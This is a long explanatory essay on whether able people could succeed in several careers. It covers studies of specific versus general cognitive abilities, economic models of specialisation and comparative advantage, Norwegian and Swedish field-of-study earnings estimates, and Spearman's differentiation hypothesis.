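This doesn't show that specific abilities have effects of their own. Suppose that only general ability affects some outcome, that it correlates with the outcome at .5, and that a verbal test correlates with general ability at .9. The verbal test will then correlate with the outcome at .45, only because it overlaps with general ability. General ability explains 25% of the variance, and adding the verbal test explains nothing more. Yet relative-importance analysis would divide the 25% into about 15% for general ability and 10% for verbal ability. Critics of such results can therefore argue that much of a specific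 score reflects general ability.

The number of scores also affects the result. Lang and Kell found that specific abilities accounted for between 71% and 82% of the explained variance, but three of the four scores in the analysis measured specific abilities. If all four scores had been equally important, the specific abilities would have accounted for 75%.

Pay is the exception, because specific abilities more than doubled the explained variance even in the incremental analysis. Among people with the same general ability, those with higher spatial ability earned more in the early 1970s, and those with higher verbal ability earned less. Lang and Kell suggest that engineers and technicians earn good wages early, while lawyers and others in prestigious jobs may have to wait. However, the analysis did not adjust for sex. Men earned much more than women at the time and tended to do better on mechanical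 and spatial tests, so part of the apparent effect of spatial ability may reflect the pay gap between men and women.

Lang and Kell advise caution about cause and effect in their account of the study for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They also note that they left out personality and motivation.

### Specific abilities separated from general ability

Edwards and DeYoung (2026), in *More than General Intelligence*, deal with the overlap differently, by constructing measures of specific abilities that are uncorrelated with general ability. Any effect of these measures should therefore be additional to that of general ability. They used two representative surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, with test scores for 11,914 and 7,008 people. The participants had taken ten tests from the battery that the US armed forces use to select and assign recruits. Edwards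 and DeYoung adjusted the scores for sex, age and ethnicity.

Besides general ability, they identified three specific abilities:

- **Tech** reflects knowledge of cars, tools, electronics and mechanics.
- **Speed** reflects quick work on simple arithmetic and coding tasks.
- **Math-verbal** is high for people who do better at mathematics than at verbal tests, and low for the reverse.

To compare the specific abilities with general ability, Edwards and DeYoung took the square root of the sum of the three squared specific effects and divided it by the effect of general ability. For occupational status in the older survey, the specific effects were .12 for speed, .06 for math-verbal and −.16 for tech, which combine to .21. The effect of general ability was .53, so the specific abilities together were about 40% as important. Across education, income and occupational status in the two surveys,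 the ratio ranged from 30% to 57%.

These percentages compare correlations. If we compare variance explained instead, the specific abilities were only about 9% to 32% as important as general ability. Edwards and DeYoung prefer correlations because squaring them to get variance explained exaggerates the difference between large and small effects. Both calculations are legitimate, but specific abilities look much less important when compared by variance, which is what earlier researchers who dismissed them usually reported.

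The ratio also doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative. At a given level of general ability, people with greater tech ability got less education and worked in lower-status occupations. Tech ability was unrelated to income overall, but greater tech ability was associated with higher income among men and lower income among women. A strength can therefore matter for where people end up without making them more successful by conventional measures.

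#### Comparisons between siblings

Family background could produce such results if, for example, parents in skilled trades taught their children about engines and also discouraged university. To reduce this problem, Edwards and DeYoung compared full siblings from about 2,000 families in the older survey. They calculated how far each person's test scores and later outcomes differed from their family's averages.

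Every association in the full sample also appeared between siblings. A sibling with greater tech ability, for instance, tended to get less education than a brother or sister with the same general ability. So anything that siblings fully share, such as their parents' income, can't be the whole explanation. But the statistical model did not work for the younger survey, so the sibling results come from a single generation. Siblings can also differ in their interests, friends and teachers, and the comparison doesn't rule out those explanations.

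#### Occupational profiles

Edwards and DeYoung then calculated the average abilities of people in 66 occupational groups in the older survey. In 25 of the groups, at least one specific ability was clearly above or below average. Mechanics, construction workers and precision metal workers were high in tech ability, while lawyers, managers, teachers and sales workers were low. Secretaries were high in speed, and engineers and natural scientists had high math-verbal scores.

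Occupation correlated most strongly with general ability (.49). Its correlation with tech ability was .32, about two-thirds as large, and among men it was about four-fifths as large as the correlation with general ability. These figures help explain how the rival views can both have support. Researchers who concluded that specific abilities add little mostly predicted how well people perform in a job they already have, whereas Edwards and DeYoung predicted which job people have and how much education and income they get.

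Their results also fit poorly with Gottfredson's claim that specific abilities distinguish only between occupations with similar mental demands. Tech ability seems to affect whether people enter skilled trades or higher-status office work, not only which profession they choose. Edwards and DeYoung cite an older comparison that fits this pattern, in which 33% of students in the top 1% for spatial ability left education after high school, compared with 7% of those in the top 1% for mathematics. But some of that gap may reflect general ability, if mathematical tests measure it better than spatial tests do.

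Only the results for tech ability are consistent across the two surveys. The effects of speed and math-verbal differed between them, and the tests behind these two measures grouped together slightly differently. Lawyers and judges in the older survey also had very high math-verbal scores, which is odd for an occupation that depends on words. Edwards and DeYoung suspect that the math-verbal measure still contained some general ability, though probably not much.

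### Choosing a field and being unable to do others

None of these studies can show how well a physicist would have done as a historian. Makel and colleagues note that nearly all of their participants were far better than the typical PhD holder at both mathematical and verbal reasoning. A participant who became an engineer because she was strongest in mathematics almost certainly had the verbal ability to earn a doctorate in history.

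The dispute over multipotentiality therefore depends partly on how the term is defined. If it means having equally high abilities, a person with an uneven profile doesn't have it. But that person can still have more than enough ability for many careers. Lubinski and Benbow's evidence is much stronger against people having equal abilities than against their having enough ability for many careers.

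They could reply that having enough ability for a career is different from excelling in it. In the SMPY samples, more ability helped at every level. Even among participants with the same highest degree, those with better math scores at age 13 were more likely to publish scientific work and to hold patents. The engineer might therefore have made a good historian but would probably have been less likely to become an outstanding one.

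The evidence from ordinary job performance is less favourable to this reply, since Nye and colleagues found no extra benefit when specific abilities matched the work. A close match may matter mainly for rare achievements such as patents and scientific papers, which supervisors' ratings of ordinary employees would not capture. Or people's ability profiles may mainly affect which work they choose, and have much less effect on how well they do it.

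### What the test scores leave unexplained

In the study of 563 adolescents, the three abilities, as the researchers measured them, left about 82% of the variance in the type of achievement unexplained. Some of this reflects how the researchers grouped people. An engineer who patents an invention for a company and one who publishes the same kind of work at a university would be in different groups, even if their ability profiles were identical. Test errors, differences in opportunity and luck must account for some of the rest.

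Interests are probably the most important missing factor. *18REST*, which presents a short questionnaire on vocational interests, argues that intelligence and personality mainly describe how people perform, while interests and values better describe what they choose to do. Lubinski and Benbow also regard interests as important. *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, an SMPY study of 677 participants, found that abilities and preferences at 13 predicted whether participants would become eminent in scientific or in humanistic fields by 50.

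The effects of interests are hard to separate from those of abilities. As *Interest–Ability Profiles* explains, people try harder to learn about things that interest them, and learning successfully makes them more interested. A child who enjoys mathematics may practise it more and get a higher score at 13, so even an early test may partly measure interest.

The problem is especially serious for tech ability, the most influential specific ability in Edwards and DeYoung's study. A teenager who likes cars will read about them, help repair them and do well on a test about cars. If he later becomes a mechanic, his interest may have caused both his test score and his choice of career. Edwards and DeYoung acknowledge this possibility. Comparing siblings does not rule it out, because one brother may like cars and the other may not.

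## The case that able people specialise because specialising pays

Economists have a simpler explanation for why able people stay in one line of work. Working hours are limited, and most people earn more by spending them all in one occupation than by dividing them between two. Marta's interests and ability profile may explain why she became an anaesthetist rather than a lawyer, but she would have had good reason to choose a single career even if she had been equally good at everything and equally interested in it. If so, we can infer very little from her one career about how many others she could have mastered.

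### Absolute and comparative advantage

A person has an absolute advantage in a task if they are better at it than someone else. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less than the other person does by doing that task instead of another.

Suppose that in a week Vera can draft 6 contracts or translate 12 documents, while Paul can draft 1 contract or translate 6 documents. Vera has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But if the firm needs 6 documents translated that week, Vera would draft 3 fewer contracts if she translated them, while Paul would draft only 1 fewer. Vera therefore has a comparative advantage in contracts and Paul has one in translation, so the firm does best if Paul does all the translation and Vera spends the whole week on contracts.

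Vera translates twice as fast as Paul, but anyone who judged their ability by what they do all day would conclude that he is the translator and she is not. Judging people's ability by their whole careers can lead to the same mistake.

### Roy's model of occupational choice

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy applied this reasoning to earnings. As *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* explains, he imagined workers choosing between fishing and hunting. In the model, everyone has a potential wage in every occupation, including those they never enter. Heckman (2022), in *Skills and Tasks in the Labor Market*, writes the wage of a person with skills *s* in occupation *i* as

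*wᵢ*(*s*) = *πᵢ* × *tᵢ*(*s*)

where *tᵢ*(*s*) is the amount of useful work the person can do in that occupation and *πᵢ* is the price of a unit of that work. The person compares these wages and takes the highest, so they choose occupation 1 over occupation 2 if *π₁t₁*(*s*) ≥ *π₂t₂*(*s*).

General ability may have no effect on this choice. Suppose a person of average ability could earn $60,000 in law or $50,000 in engineering, and a more able person could earn 50% more in either, which is $90,000 or $75,000. Both would choose law, because it pays each of them 20% more than engineering. If people differed only in this way, everyone would choose law at these wages. Engineers' pay would have to rise until the two occupations were equally attractive, and people's occupations would then be unrelated to their ability.

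Ability probably raises wages more in some jobs than in others. *Comparative Advantage, Learning, and Sectoral Wage Determination* (2002) reports that high-wage occupations and industries employ more skilled workers and also pay more for skill. Suppose a person of average ability could earn $50,000 in law or $55,000 in teaching, and that greater ability raises the law wage by 50% but the teaching wage by only 20%. The average person would choose teaching. The more able person would choose law, which would pay her $75,000, over teaching, which would pay her $66,000. Because she never teaches, nobody will observe that she would have been a better-than-average teacher too.

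This makes it hard to infer from people's careers how well they would have done in other careers. The table applies the model to an invented population in which potential wages in law and teaching correlate at .8 and half the people choose each career. The logarithms of potential wages follow bell curves. The figures show how many standard deviations the average lawyer and the average teacher are above or below the whole population's average potential wages.

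| | Lawyers, in law | Lawyers, in teaching | Teachers, in law | Teachers, in teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential wages equally spread out in both occupations | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Potential wages twice as spread out in law | +0.71 | +0.36 | −0.71 | −0.36 |

When potential wages are equally spread out in law and teaching, people are above average in the occupation they chose and below average in the other, even though potential wages in the two are highly correlated. When ability matters more in law, the lawyers would also have been better teachers than the people who chose teaching, but each person still has one career.

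Earnings data also don't show how badly some people would do in work they avoid. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, show that under Roy's original assumptions, earnings are less unequal when people choose work by comparative advantage than if they were assigned to occupations at random. For example, people who would be terrible at hunting go fishing instead, so the data never include the low wages they would have earned as hunters.

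### Why a skill pays more the more a person uses it

Roy's model explains which occupation people choose, but it takes their skills as given. *Specialization and Human Capital* (Rosen, 1983) gives a reason to specialise that applies even to people with no natural comparative advantage. Learning a skill requires about the same investment however much a person later uses it, so the return on that investment rises in proportion to how much the skill is used.

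If a profession takes 10,000 hours to learn, someone who then practises it for 60,000 hours has spent ten minutes learning for every hour of work. Someone who splits the same 60,000 hours between two such professions has spent twenty minutes, because they had to learn both.

People gain from specialising partly because they usually get better at a task the more time they spend on it. Suppose that output in a field is a person's ability multiplied by the square of their weekly hours. A person who works 40 hours in one field then produces 1,600 units per unit of ability, compared with 800 if they split those hours equally between two fields (400 in each). Splitting the week therefore halves total output, whatever the person's ability.

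An average specialist has an ability of 1. Someone twice as able who divides her week equally between two fields produces 800 units in each, half of what the specialist produces in one. She spends half as much time on each field, so her hourly output in both matches the specialist's. By the standard of present skill, she is good at two careers, but she would double her total output by giving one of them up.

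The squared hours come from assuming that doubling the time spent learning doubles a person's hourly productivity. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) models people who divide their time in each field between acquiring skill and using it. If hourly productivity is proportional to learning time to the power *θ*, the best division gives an output proportional to total time to the power 1 + *θ*, which is the square of total time when *θ* = 1.

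That is probably too strong for most jobs, because it implies that a nurse who works half the usual week is only half as good per hour as a full-time colleague. If *θ* is 0.2, dividing the week between two fields reduces output by about 13% instead of 50%. This weakens the case for specialising, since a modest advantage from variety or security could outweigh the lost output. But the loss is still the same percentage at every level of ability.

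### When faster learning favours breadth

The calculation so far assumes that ability multiplies output. Schmidt and Hunter's account of job performance suggests that ability works mostly by speeding up learning, which could change the result. If an able person can learn a second career faster, they give up less time in their first. But they could also use the time saved to get further in their first career.

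Whether people gain from breadth depends on how much there is left to learn. Suppose a person has 40 years to divide between learning and working, and an average person needs 10 years to learn each career. After that, more learning brings no improvement.

| Learning speed | Years of work with one career | Years of work with two careers | Loss from the second career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 | 20 | 33% |
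| Twice the average | 35 | 30 | 14% |
| Five times the average | 38 | 36 | 5% |

Here, more able people need much less time to learn a second career, but nobody has a reason to learn one unless it brings some extra benefit. If having two careers makes each year of work worth 20% more, perhaps because the two kinds of knowledge combine well, everyone who learns more than 1.75 times as fast as average should have two careers, and everyone else should have one.

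The result changes if skill keeps increasing with every year of learning. Suppose a person's yearly output equals their learning speed multiplied by the years they have spent learning. With a single career, the best plan is to learn for 20 years and work for 20, which gives a total output of 400 times their learning speed. With two careers, they learn for 10 years and work for 10 in each, and the total is 200 times their learning speed. Fast learners produce more under either plan, but a second career halves their output, just as it does for everyone else. A 20% benefit from combining careers is therefore no longer enough to make a second career worthwhile for anyone.

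Real occupations fall between these extremes. In the mid-level jobs that Schmidt and Hunter describe, performance levels off after about five years, so a fast learner would soon have little to gain from further learning. Research and invention seem closer to the open-ended case. The follow-up studies of mathematically gifted children found that greater ability still mattered within the top 1%, which suggests that the most able still had something to gain from going deeper into their fields.

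If this is right, able people should find it easiest to combine occupations that require little ability, such as Tomas's bus driving and bookkeeping, but those occupations usually pay too little to attract them. In the demanding professions, where general ability helps most, they also have the strongest reason to stay in one field.

### Coordination costs as the limit to specialisation

Specialising doesn't always pay, or doctors would treat one disease each and historians would study a single year. Adam Smith thought the main limit on specialisation was the size of the market. A village can't support a full-time heart surgeon, for example. Becker and Murphy argue that market size is rarely the limit in modern cities, where many people compete to offer the same specialised service. They think the usual limit is the cost of coordinating specialists, who may misunderstand each other, shirk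 or demand a larger share of the proceeds.

In their model, a team of *n* people divides up a set of tasks, and each does 1/*n* of them. Output per person, after costs, is

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

where *B* is the benefit of specialisation, *C* is the cost of coordination and *H* is general knowledge. Both *B* and *C* increase with *n*. The best team size is the point at which one more specialist would add as much to coordination costs as to output.

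In a numerical example, the benefit of working in a team of *n* people is *H* × √*n*, where *H* is their general knowledge, and the cost of coordinating them is *n*^1.5/30. When *H* is 1, the best team has 10 people. If coordination costs double, the best team has 5 people, and each covers twice as many tasks. If general knowledge doubles instead, the best team has 20 people, and each covers half as many tasks as in the team of 10. More knowledgeable people specialise more because general knowledge makes their specialised learning more productive.

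In the model, *H* is knowledge that everyone in the team has, rather than general ability, and all the workers are identical at the start. The model therefore does not quite justify the conclusion that abler people should specialise more. But Becker and Murphy extend the argument to differences between sectors, and conclude that people in sectors with more human capital tend to specialise in a narrower range of tasks.

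Becker and Murphy's examples from medicine fit their theory. Most paediatricians treat all kinds of childhood illness, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would otherwise have to consult several specialists. Some doctors specialise in childhood cancer or liver disease, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat. In the nineteenth century, no more than about 15% of American doctors were specialists, compared with over 75% by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. They note that doctors in Canada and western Europe were much less specialised. Canadian doctors are presumably no less able, so the difference must come from how countries organise medicine.

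Coordination costs can also make breadth worthwhile. Some people who study the economics of law take advanced degrees in both subjects, which removes the need for a lawyer and an economist to explain their fields to each other. Fewer people combine economics with medicine, which Becker and Murphy attribute to the much greater investment a medical degree requires. As in the earlier calculation about learning speed, people are more likely to add a second field when they can learn it quickly and when the two are worth more together than separately.

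Becker and Murphy also challenge the view that people's ability profiles decide where they excel. They assume that workers start out identical and become different by specialising, and they say that the differences produced this way are "far more important" than intrinsic ones. If that is right, an experienced steelworker would be a poor programmer mainly because he has spent his career making steel. But Becker and Murphy do not test this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the studies that measured abilities at 13 and found that they predicted people's fields decades later, although those abilities explained only a modest share of the differences.

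### The growth of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. Those who learn a narrower field will need to work in teams more often.

In his model, the amount an inventor has to learn is the breadth of their expertise multiplied by the depth of knowledge in their area. If depth doubles and the inventor spends no more time learning, breadth has to fall by half. An abler person could presumably learn more in the same time, but they would face the same trade-off.

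Jones tested the idea on US patents. The data covered 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and he obtained birth dates for about 55,000 inventors from a public website. He found three trends:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch to a different technological field between one patent and the next. Jones interprets the decline as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade.

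Team size rose in all 36 technological categories, and field switching fell in 34 of them, although the fall was statistically significant in only 20.

Jones also compared fields at the same point in time. He estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less often, but the inventors were hardly any older when they made their first invention. The average age was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones's explanation is that people choosing a career would avoid a field that required much more study than another for the same expected income. Inventors in fields with more knowledge behind them therefore study for about as long as anyone else but learn a narrower range of material.

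The evidence on team size is the strongest of the three. The inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample, though controlling for the differences he could observe changed the results little. The measure of specialisation is more seriously limited because it covers only inventors who worked alone and applied for another patent within three years, and such people became less typical as teams grew. The decline in switching fields is also small, at about 3 percentage points per decade. Jones equates this with 6%, which implies that roughly half of these inventors' consecutive patents were still in different fields. Jones used 414 fields, which are narrow enough that many of the switches would not count as a change of career.

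Cheaper communication could also have encouraged larger teams and narrower expertise, as Becker and Murphy's theory predicts, but it would not easily explain why inventors started later. The trend towards narrower expertise seems to extend beyond these patents. The forum post *against the burden of knowledge*, which disputes that theory, cites evidence that it is becoming less common and less rewarding for researchers and inventors to contribute to several fields.

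Inventors now have more to learn in each field before they can contribute, so someone who might once have become a leading chemist and a leading engineer may now be able to become only one of them. This does not mean that inventors have become less able to learn a second field.

### Estimating earnings in careers people did not choose

The theories explain why an able person might have only one career, but they don't show how well that person would have done in others. Economists have tried to estimate this in several ways, mostly measuring success by earnings.

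In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men. By 2010 the figure was 62%. Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow (2019) assume that any change in innate talent for these professions was the same across groups. On that assumption, many women and black men in 1960 could have done well in professions they did not enter. Using a version of Roy's model, they estimate that the change in who does which job explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in market output per person over the period. That share depends on the model, but the change in the professions is strong evidence that the careers people have can be a poor guide to the careers they could have had.

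#### Models fitted to wages

Heckman and Sedlacek fitted Roy's model to American wage data in *Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Market Wage Functions* (1985). They divided work into manufacturing and everything else. Each worker has a wage in only one sector at a time, so they needed assumptions to estimate the other. The simple model assumes that the logarithms of potential wages follow bell curves. It also assumes that market changes affect the price of each kind of work but don't alter how schooling, experience and other traits affect the amount of work a person can do.

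The data contradicted both assumptions. Heckman and Sedlacek then built a more flexible model in which people could also choose not to take paid work and could care about things other than pay. In *Self-selection and the Distribution of Hourly Wages* (1990), they again rejected the simple Roy model, as well as a one-skill model in which a more productive worker is more productive by the same proportion in every sector. A revised model with comparative advantage did much better.

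This is evidence against the idea that workers differ only in a single general ability. It is weaker evidence about versatility across careers, because many people could change sector without changing occupation. Manufacturing, for example, employs accountants as well as welders. The estimates of what workers would have earned elsewhere also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, which nobody can check directly.

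#### Norwegian university applicants

*Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection* (Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad, 2014) estimates the missing earnings with fewer assumptions of this kind. Norwegians apply to nearly all universities and colleges through one central system. They rank up to fifteen courses, and the system offers places in order of school grades. When a course is full, applicants just above its cutoff get in and those just below are offered a course further down their list. Nobody knows the cutoffs in advance, so which side a borderline applicant falls on is close to random.

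The rankings matter as much as the cutoffs, because some people who narrowly miss a place in science study teaching instead, and others study engineering. Kirkebøen and colleagues knew each applicant's next choice, so among people who ranked science first and teaching second, they could compare those who made the science cutoff with those who missed it. They could do the same for people who ranked teaching first and science second. Their sample had about 50,000 applicants, and they measured earnings eight years after application.

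If people differed only in one general ability, the payoff to one field relative to another would be the same whichever field they preferred. For example, if science graduates earned 30% more than they would have earned as teachers, then teachers who could have studied science would have given up the same premium. If people instead choose fields that suit them, both groups could earn more in the field they preferred. The table gives the estimates for five pairs of fields, in thousands of US dollars a year.

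| Pair of fields (A and B) | Gain from A for people who preferred A to B | Gain from B for people who preferred B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Science and teaching | 38.6 | 23.5 |
| Science and health | 29.6 | 28.9 |
| Social science and humanities | 18.7 | 21.4 |
| Business and teaching | 31.0 | −21.1 |
| Business and humanities | 48.1 | −42.2 |

In the first three pairs, both groups earned more in the field they preferred. In the last two, people who chose teaching or humanities over business gave up a lot of money, perhaps because they cared more about the work. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about $7,000 to $14,000. But when Kirkebøen and colleagues compared percentage differences in earnings across all their pairs, most results pointed towards comparative advantage.

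The gains are large compared with the applicants' average earnings of $55,500. People whose next choice was science would have earned only about $27,300 on average in that field. At first sight, someone who does well in one field may therefore do badly in another, even if their school grades are good enough for both.

Another possible explanation is that people who missed their first choice worked less hard in a field they did not want. Early pay can also be a poor guide to later success, and eight years after applying, some people will only recently have finished their studies. The results apply only to those whose degree depended on the cutoff. Clearing it raised the share who completed their preferred field from about 46% to 62%, so the estimates describe roughly one in six borderline applicants. Outstanding students, who were never near a cutoff, may be quite different.

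#### Swedish secondary schools

*Long-Run Returns to Field of Study in Secondary School* (Dahl, Rooth and Stenberg, 2020) used the same approach with Swedes who chose a field of study at 16. Its data cover every student from 1977 to 1991 and follow their earnings for more than two decades, into the prime of their careers.

Students who preferred natural science to business earned 5.7% more if they completed natural science, and those with the opposite preference earned 9.3% more if they completed business. If there were only one kind of skill, a gain for one group would have meant a loss of about the same size for the other. But the pattern was less consistent than in Norway. Of the ten pairs of academic fields, five were consistent with comparative advantage, three with random sorting and two with comparative disadvantage, in which people tended to prefer the field that suited them less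 well financially. Sixteen-year-olds may not know what they are good at, or may care about things other than pay.

A borderline student who ended up in business instead of natural science, or the reverse, lost less than a tenth of their earnings. That adds up to a lot of money over a lifetime, and Dahl and colleagues note that many of their estimates exceed the return to two extra years of education. But a loss of this size hardly suggests that the students were incapable of doing well in the other field. The Norwegian losses were much larger, perhaps because a university degree commits people more firmly to a career, or because the Norwegian estimates are less precise and come from earlier in people's working lives.

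Neither study estimates how closely a person's success in one field correlates with their success in another. Both estimate average gains, which are compatible with a high correlation. If everyone earned exactly 8% more in their preferred field than in their next choice, the best-paid people in one field would still have been among the best-paid in the other.

Dahl and colleagues also found that later university subjects and occupations explained most of the differences in adult earnings. For example, students who took business at school were more likely to study finance or marketing at university and to become bankers or sales managers. Some of what looks like a difference in talent at forty may therefore have begun at sixteen, when one student's grades fell just above a cutoff and another's just below it.

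## Whether abilities become more uneven at high levels of general ability

Career counsellors have often described gifted students as multipotential, meaning they suit so many careers that they may put off choosing for years. Lubinski and Benbow attribute this impression to tests that are too easy for these students. Spearman's much older hypothesis goes further, holding that mental abilities are less closely related among able people than among everyone else. If so, a high overall score would be a poorer guide to how broad an able person's talents are.

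### Ceiling effects and flat profiles

A ceiling effect occurs when a test has too few hard questions to separate the most able people who take it. Lubinski and Benbow note that the top 1% contains over a third of the whole range of ability, so a ceiling effect can hide large differences among people in that group.

In *Multipotentiality Among the Intellectually Gifted* (1996), Achter, Lubinski and Benbow tested the counsellors' claim on more than 1,000 gifted adolescents in four cohorts. They used SAT scores from about age 13 to reduce ceiling effects, and called a profile flat if the mathematical and verbal scores were less than one standard deviation apart. The proportions with flat profiles in the four cohorts were 51.9%, 61.8%, 28.1% and 57.9%. When they also required flat profiles of interests and values, only 4.8% qualified.

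The 4.8% figure best supports the case against multipotentiality, but it is low partly because people had to meet three requirements to be counted. If half of people met each requirement, and the three were unrelated, only 12.5% would meet all three. The requirements also mix what people can do with what they want to do. A student who loves physics and is bored by law does not have a flat profile of interests, but she might still make a good lawyer. On ability alone, more than half of the adolescents in three of the four cohorts had flat profiles.

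Those percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose that mathematical and verbal ability correlate at .7 and follow bell curves. In the general population, 80% of people would have a flat profile by the one-standard-deviation rule, but only 48% would with a cut-off of half a standard deviation. The number of abilities matters too. If spatial ability also correlated at .7 with the other two, and all three scores had to be within one standard deviation of each other, the 80% would fall to 60%. Because the same population can produce all these figures, no single percentage can show whether gifted people are multipotential.

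### How the choice of sample makes profiles uneven

People in the cohort with only 28.1% flat profiles qualified through an extreme score on either test. Selecting people this way, as in the two samples from the top 1 in 10,000, makes uneven profiles more common even if abilities are as closely related in able people as in everyone else.

The reason is regression towards the mean. If mathematical and verbal ability correlate at .7, people selected for mathematics are on average only 70% as far above the mean in verbal ability as in mathematics. The gap is the remaining 30% of their lead in mathematics, so it grows as the standard in mathematics rises. The table shows the results, in standard deviations, for people selected on mathematics alone and for people selected on the total of both scores.

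| Group | Average in mathematics | Average in verbal | Average gap | Share with a flat profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Top 1% in mathematics | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics | 3.96 | 2.77 | 1.19 | 40% |
| Top 1% on the total | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0 | 80% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 on the total | 3.65 | 3.65 | 0 | 80% |

The correlation across the population is .7 in every case. Among people chosen for mathematics, the average gap grows from 0.80 to 1.19 as the standard rises, and flat profiles become a minority. Choosing people for their total score instead leaves flat profiles exactly as common as in the general population, however high the standard.

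If people could qualify on either test, as in the cohort where 28.1% had flat profiles, the model predicts flat profiles for about 55% of the top 1% and 37% of the top 1 in 10,000. If the correlation between the tests were .65 instead of .7, the figure for the top 1 in 10,000 would be about 28%. The close match with the cohort is partly luck, because the model uses the standard deviations of the whole population, which may differ from those in the study. But selection alone would produce a figure roughly as low as the cohort's.

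Easy tests would hide most of this unevenness. If everyone more than two standard deviations above average got the maximum score, about 85% of the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics would also get the maximum on the verbal test, and would seem equally good at both. But 60% of that top 1 in 10,000 would have a gap of more than one standard deviation between their mathematical and verbal abilities.

Real profiles in such samples vary widely. Lubinski and Benbow show that among children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics, some had even more impressive verbal scores, while others were only around the top 1% cut-off for verbal ability.

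### Spearman's differentiation hypothesis

Selection can make profiles uneven while the relationship between abilities stays the same. Spearman proposed in 1927 that the relationship itself changes, with tests correlating less strongly among abler people. Psychologists call this the differentiation hypothesis, or Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) reports that his evidence was an average correlation of .466 between twelve tests among 78 ordinary children, compared with .782 among 22 children he classed as "defective".

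Spearman compared general ability to the fuel that powers a set of engines. Doubling the fuel does not double an engine's speed, so beyond some point the quality of each engine matters more. Detterman later argued, along similar lines, that a deficit in an important central process holds back everything that depends on it, which forces a person's abilities towards the same low level. Process overlap theory, which explains the g factor by shared attention processes, is compatible with this account because people with weak attention would be limited by it on many tests.

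*Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996) describes another explanation for why abilities might become more uneven as general ability rises, using an analogy with household spending. Poor households spend most of their money on food, housing and clothes, while rich ones spend it in many different ways. Similarly, people with more general ability may have more freedom to apply it to whatever interests them.

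#### Where in the range the correlations fall

Detterman and Daniel revived the hypothesis in 1989 by dividing the people used to standardise two Wechsler intelligence tests into five bands of ability. The table gives the average correlations between subtests in each band, as Deary and colleagues report them.

| IQ band | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | .56 | .42 |
| 78–92 | .37 | .29 |
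| 93–107 | .30 | .26 |
| 108–122 | .25 | .21 |
| Above 122 | .26 | .22 |

Range restriction within each band makes these correlations lower than those in the whole population. Tucker-Drob describes the same study as finding a fall from about .7 to .4, presumably after correction for range restriction. But the usual correction assumes that the correlation is the same at every level of ability, which is the point in dispute.

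The largest fall is between the lowest band and the next, and there is none between the top two. This matters for careers because most people who consider law, medicine or engineering are in the upper bands. On these figures, abilities are no more loosely connected among people with an IQ of 130 than among people with an IQ of 115.

Deary and colleagues looked for differentiation within the normal range, using eight tests taken by 10,535 Irish pupils. Choosing pupils by their total score would have lowered the correlations between tests, because among people with similar totals, anyone who does better on one test must do worse on others. The researchers therefore used one test to select two equally varied groups, one around IQ 90 and the other around IQ 110, and examined only the other seven tests. They repeated this with each of the eight tests.

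On average, the first factor explained about 50% of the variance in the lower groups and 48% in the higher ones. With seven tests, that means the average correlation fell from about .41 to .39. The result depended considerably on which test was used to select the groups. When the researchers selected pupils on verbal, numerical or spatial ability, the first factor explained about 6.5 percentage points more of the variance in the lower group, as predicted. When they selected on abstract reasoning, it explained more than 5 points more in the higher group, although few pupils scored high enough on that test to be in that group.

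Results from other comparisons of high- and low-ability groups vary just as widely. In the studies Tucker-Drob reviews, the first factor explained 2 to 23 percentage points more of the variance in the less able group, and one careful study of older twins found no difference.

### Estimating the change without dividing people into groups

Splitting people into high and low groups discards information, and the result can depend on where the researcher makes the split. Tucker-Drob instead fitted a curve to the scores of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. Leaving out the terms for age, his model for each ability is

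*y* = *λ₁g* + *λ₂g²* + *u*

where *y* is a person's score on that ability, *g* is their general ability and *u* is the part specific to that ability. If *λ₂* is zero, each extra unit of general ability raises the score by the same amount, *λ₁*. If *λ₂* is negative, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The slope at any point is *λ₁* + 2*λ₂g*.

Tucker-Drob's results consistently supported differentiation by ability but were less clear on whether abilities separate with age. Later researchers have applied similar models to much more data. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* combines 29 samples totaling 42,207 German children and adolescents, and estimates *λ₂* at −.046 (95% confidence interval −.064 to −.028).

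That looks tiny, but its effect adds up. If *λ₁* were .7 for every test, one extra standard deviation of general ability would add .88 standard deviations to a test score at an IQ of 70, .70 at 100 and .52 at 130. In three equally varied groups centred on those levels, the tests would correlate at roughly .61, .49 and .34. Because the model has a steady decline built in, it can't show whether the fall stops at some point, as it seemed to in Detterman and Daniel's top two bands.

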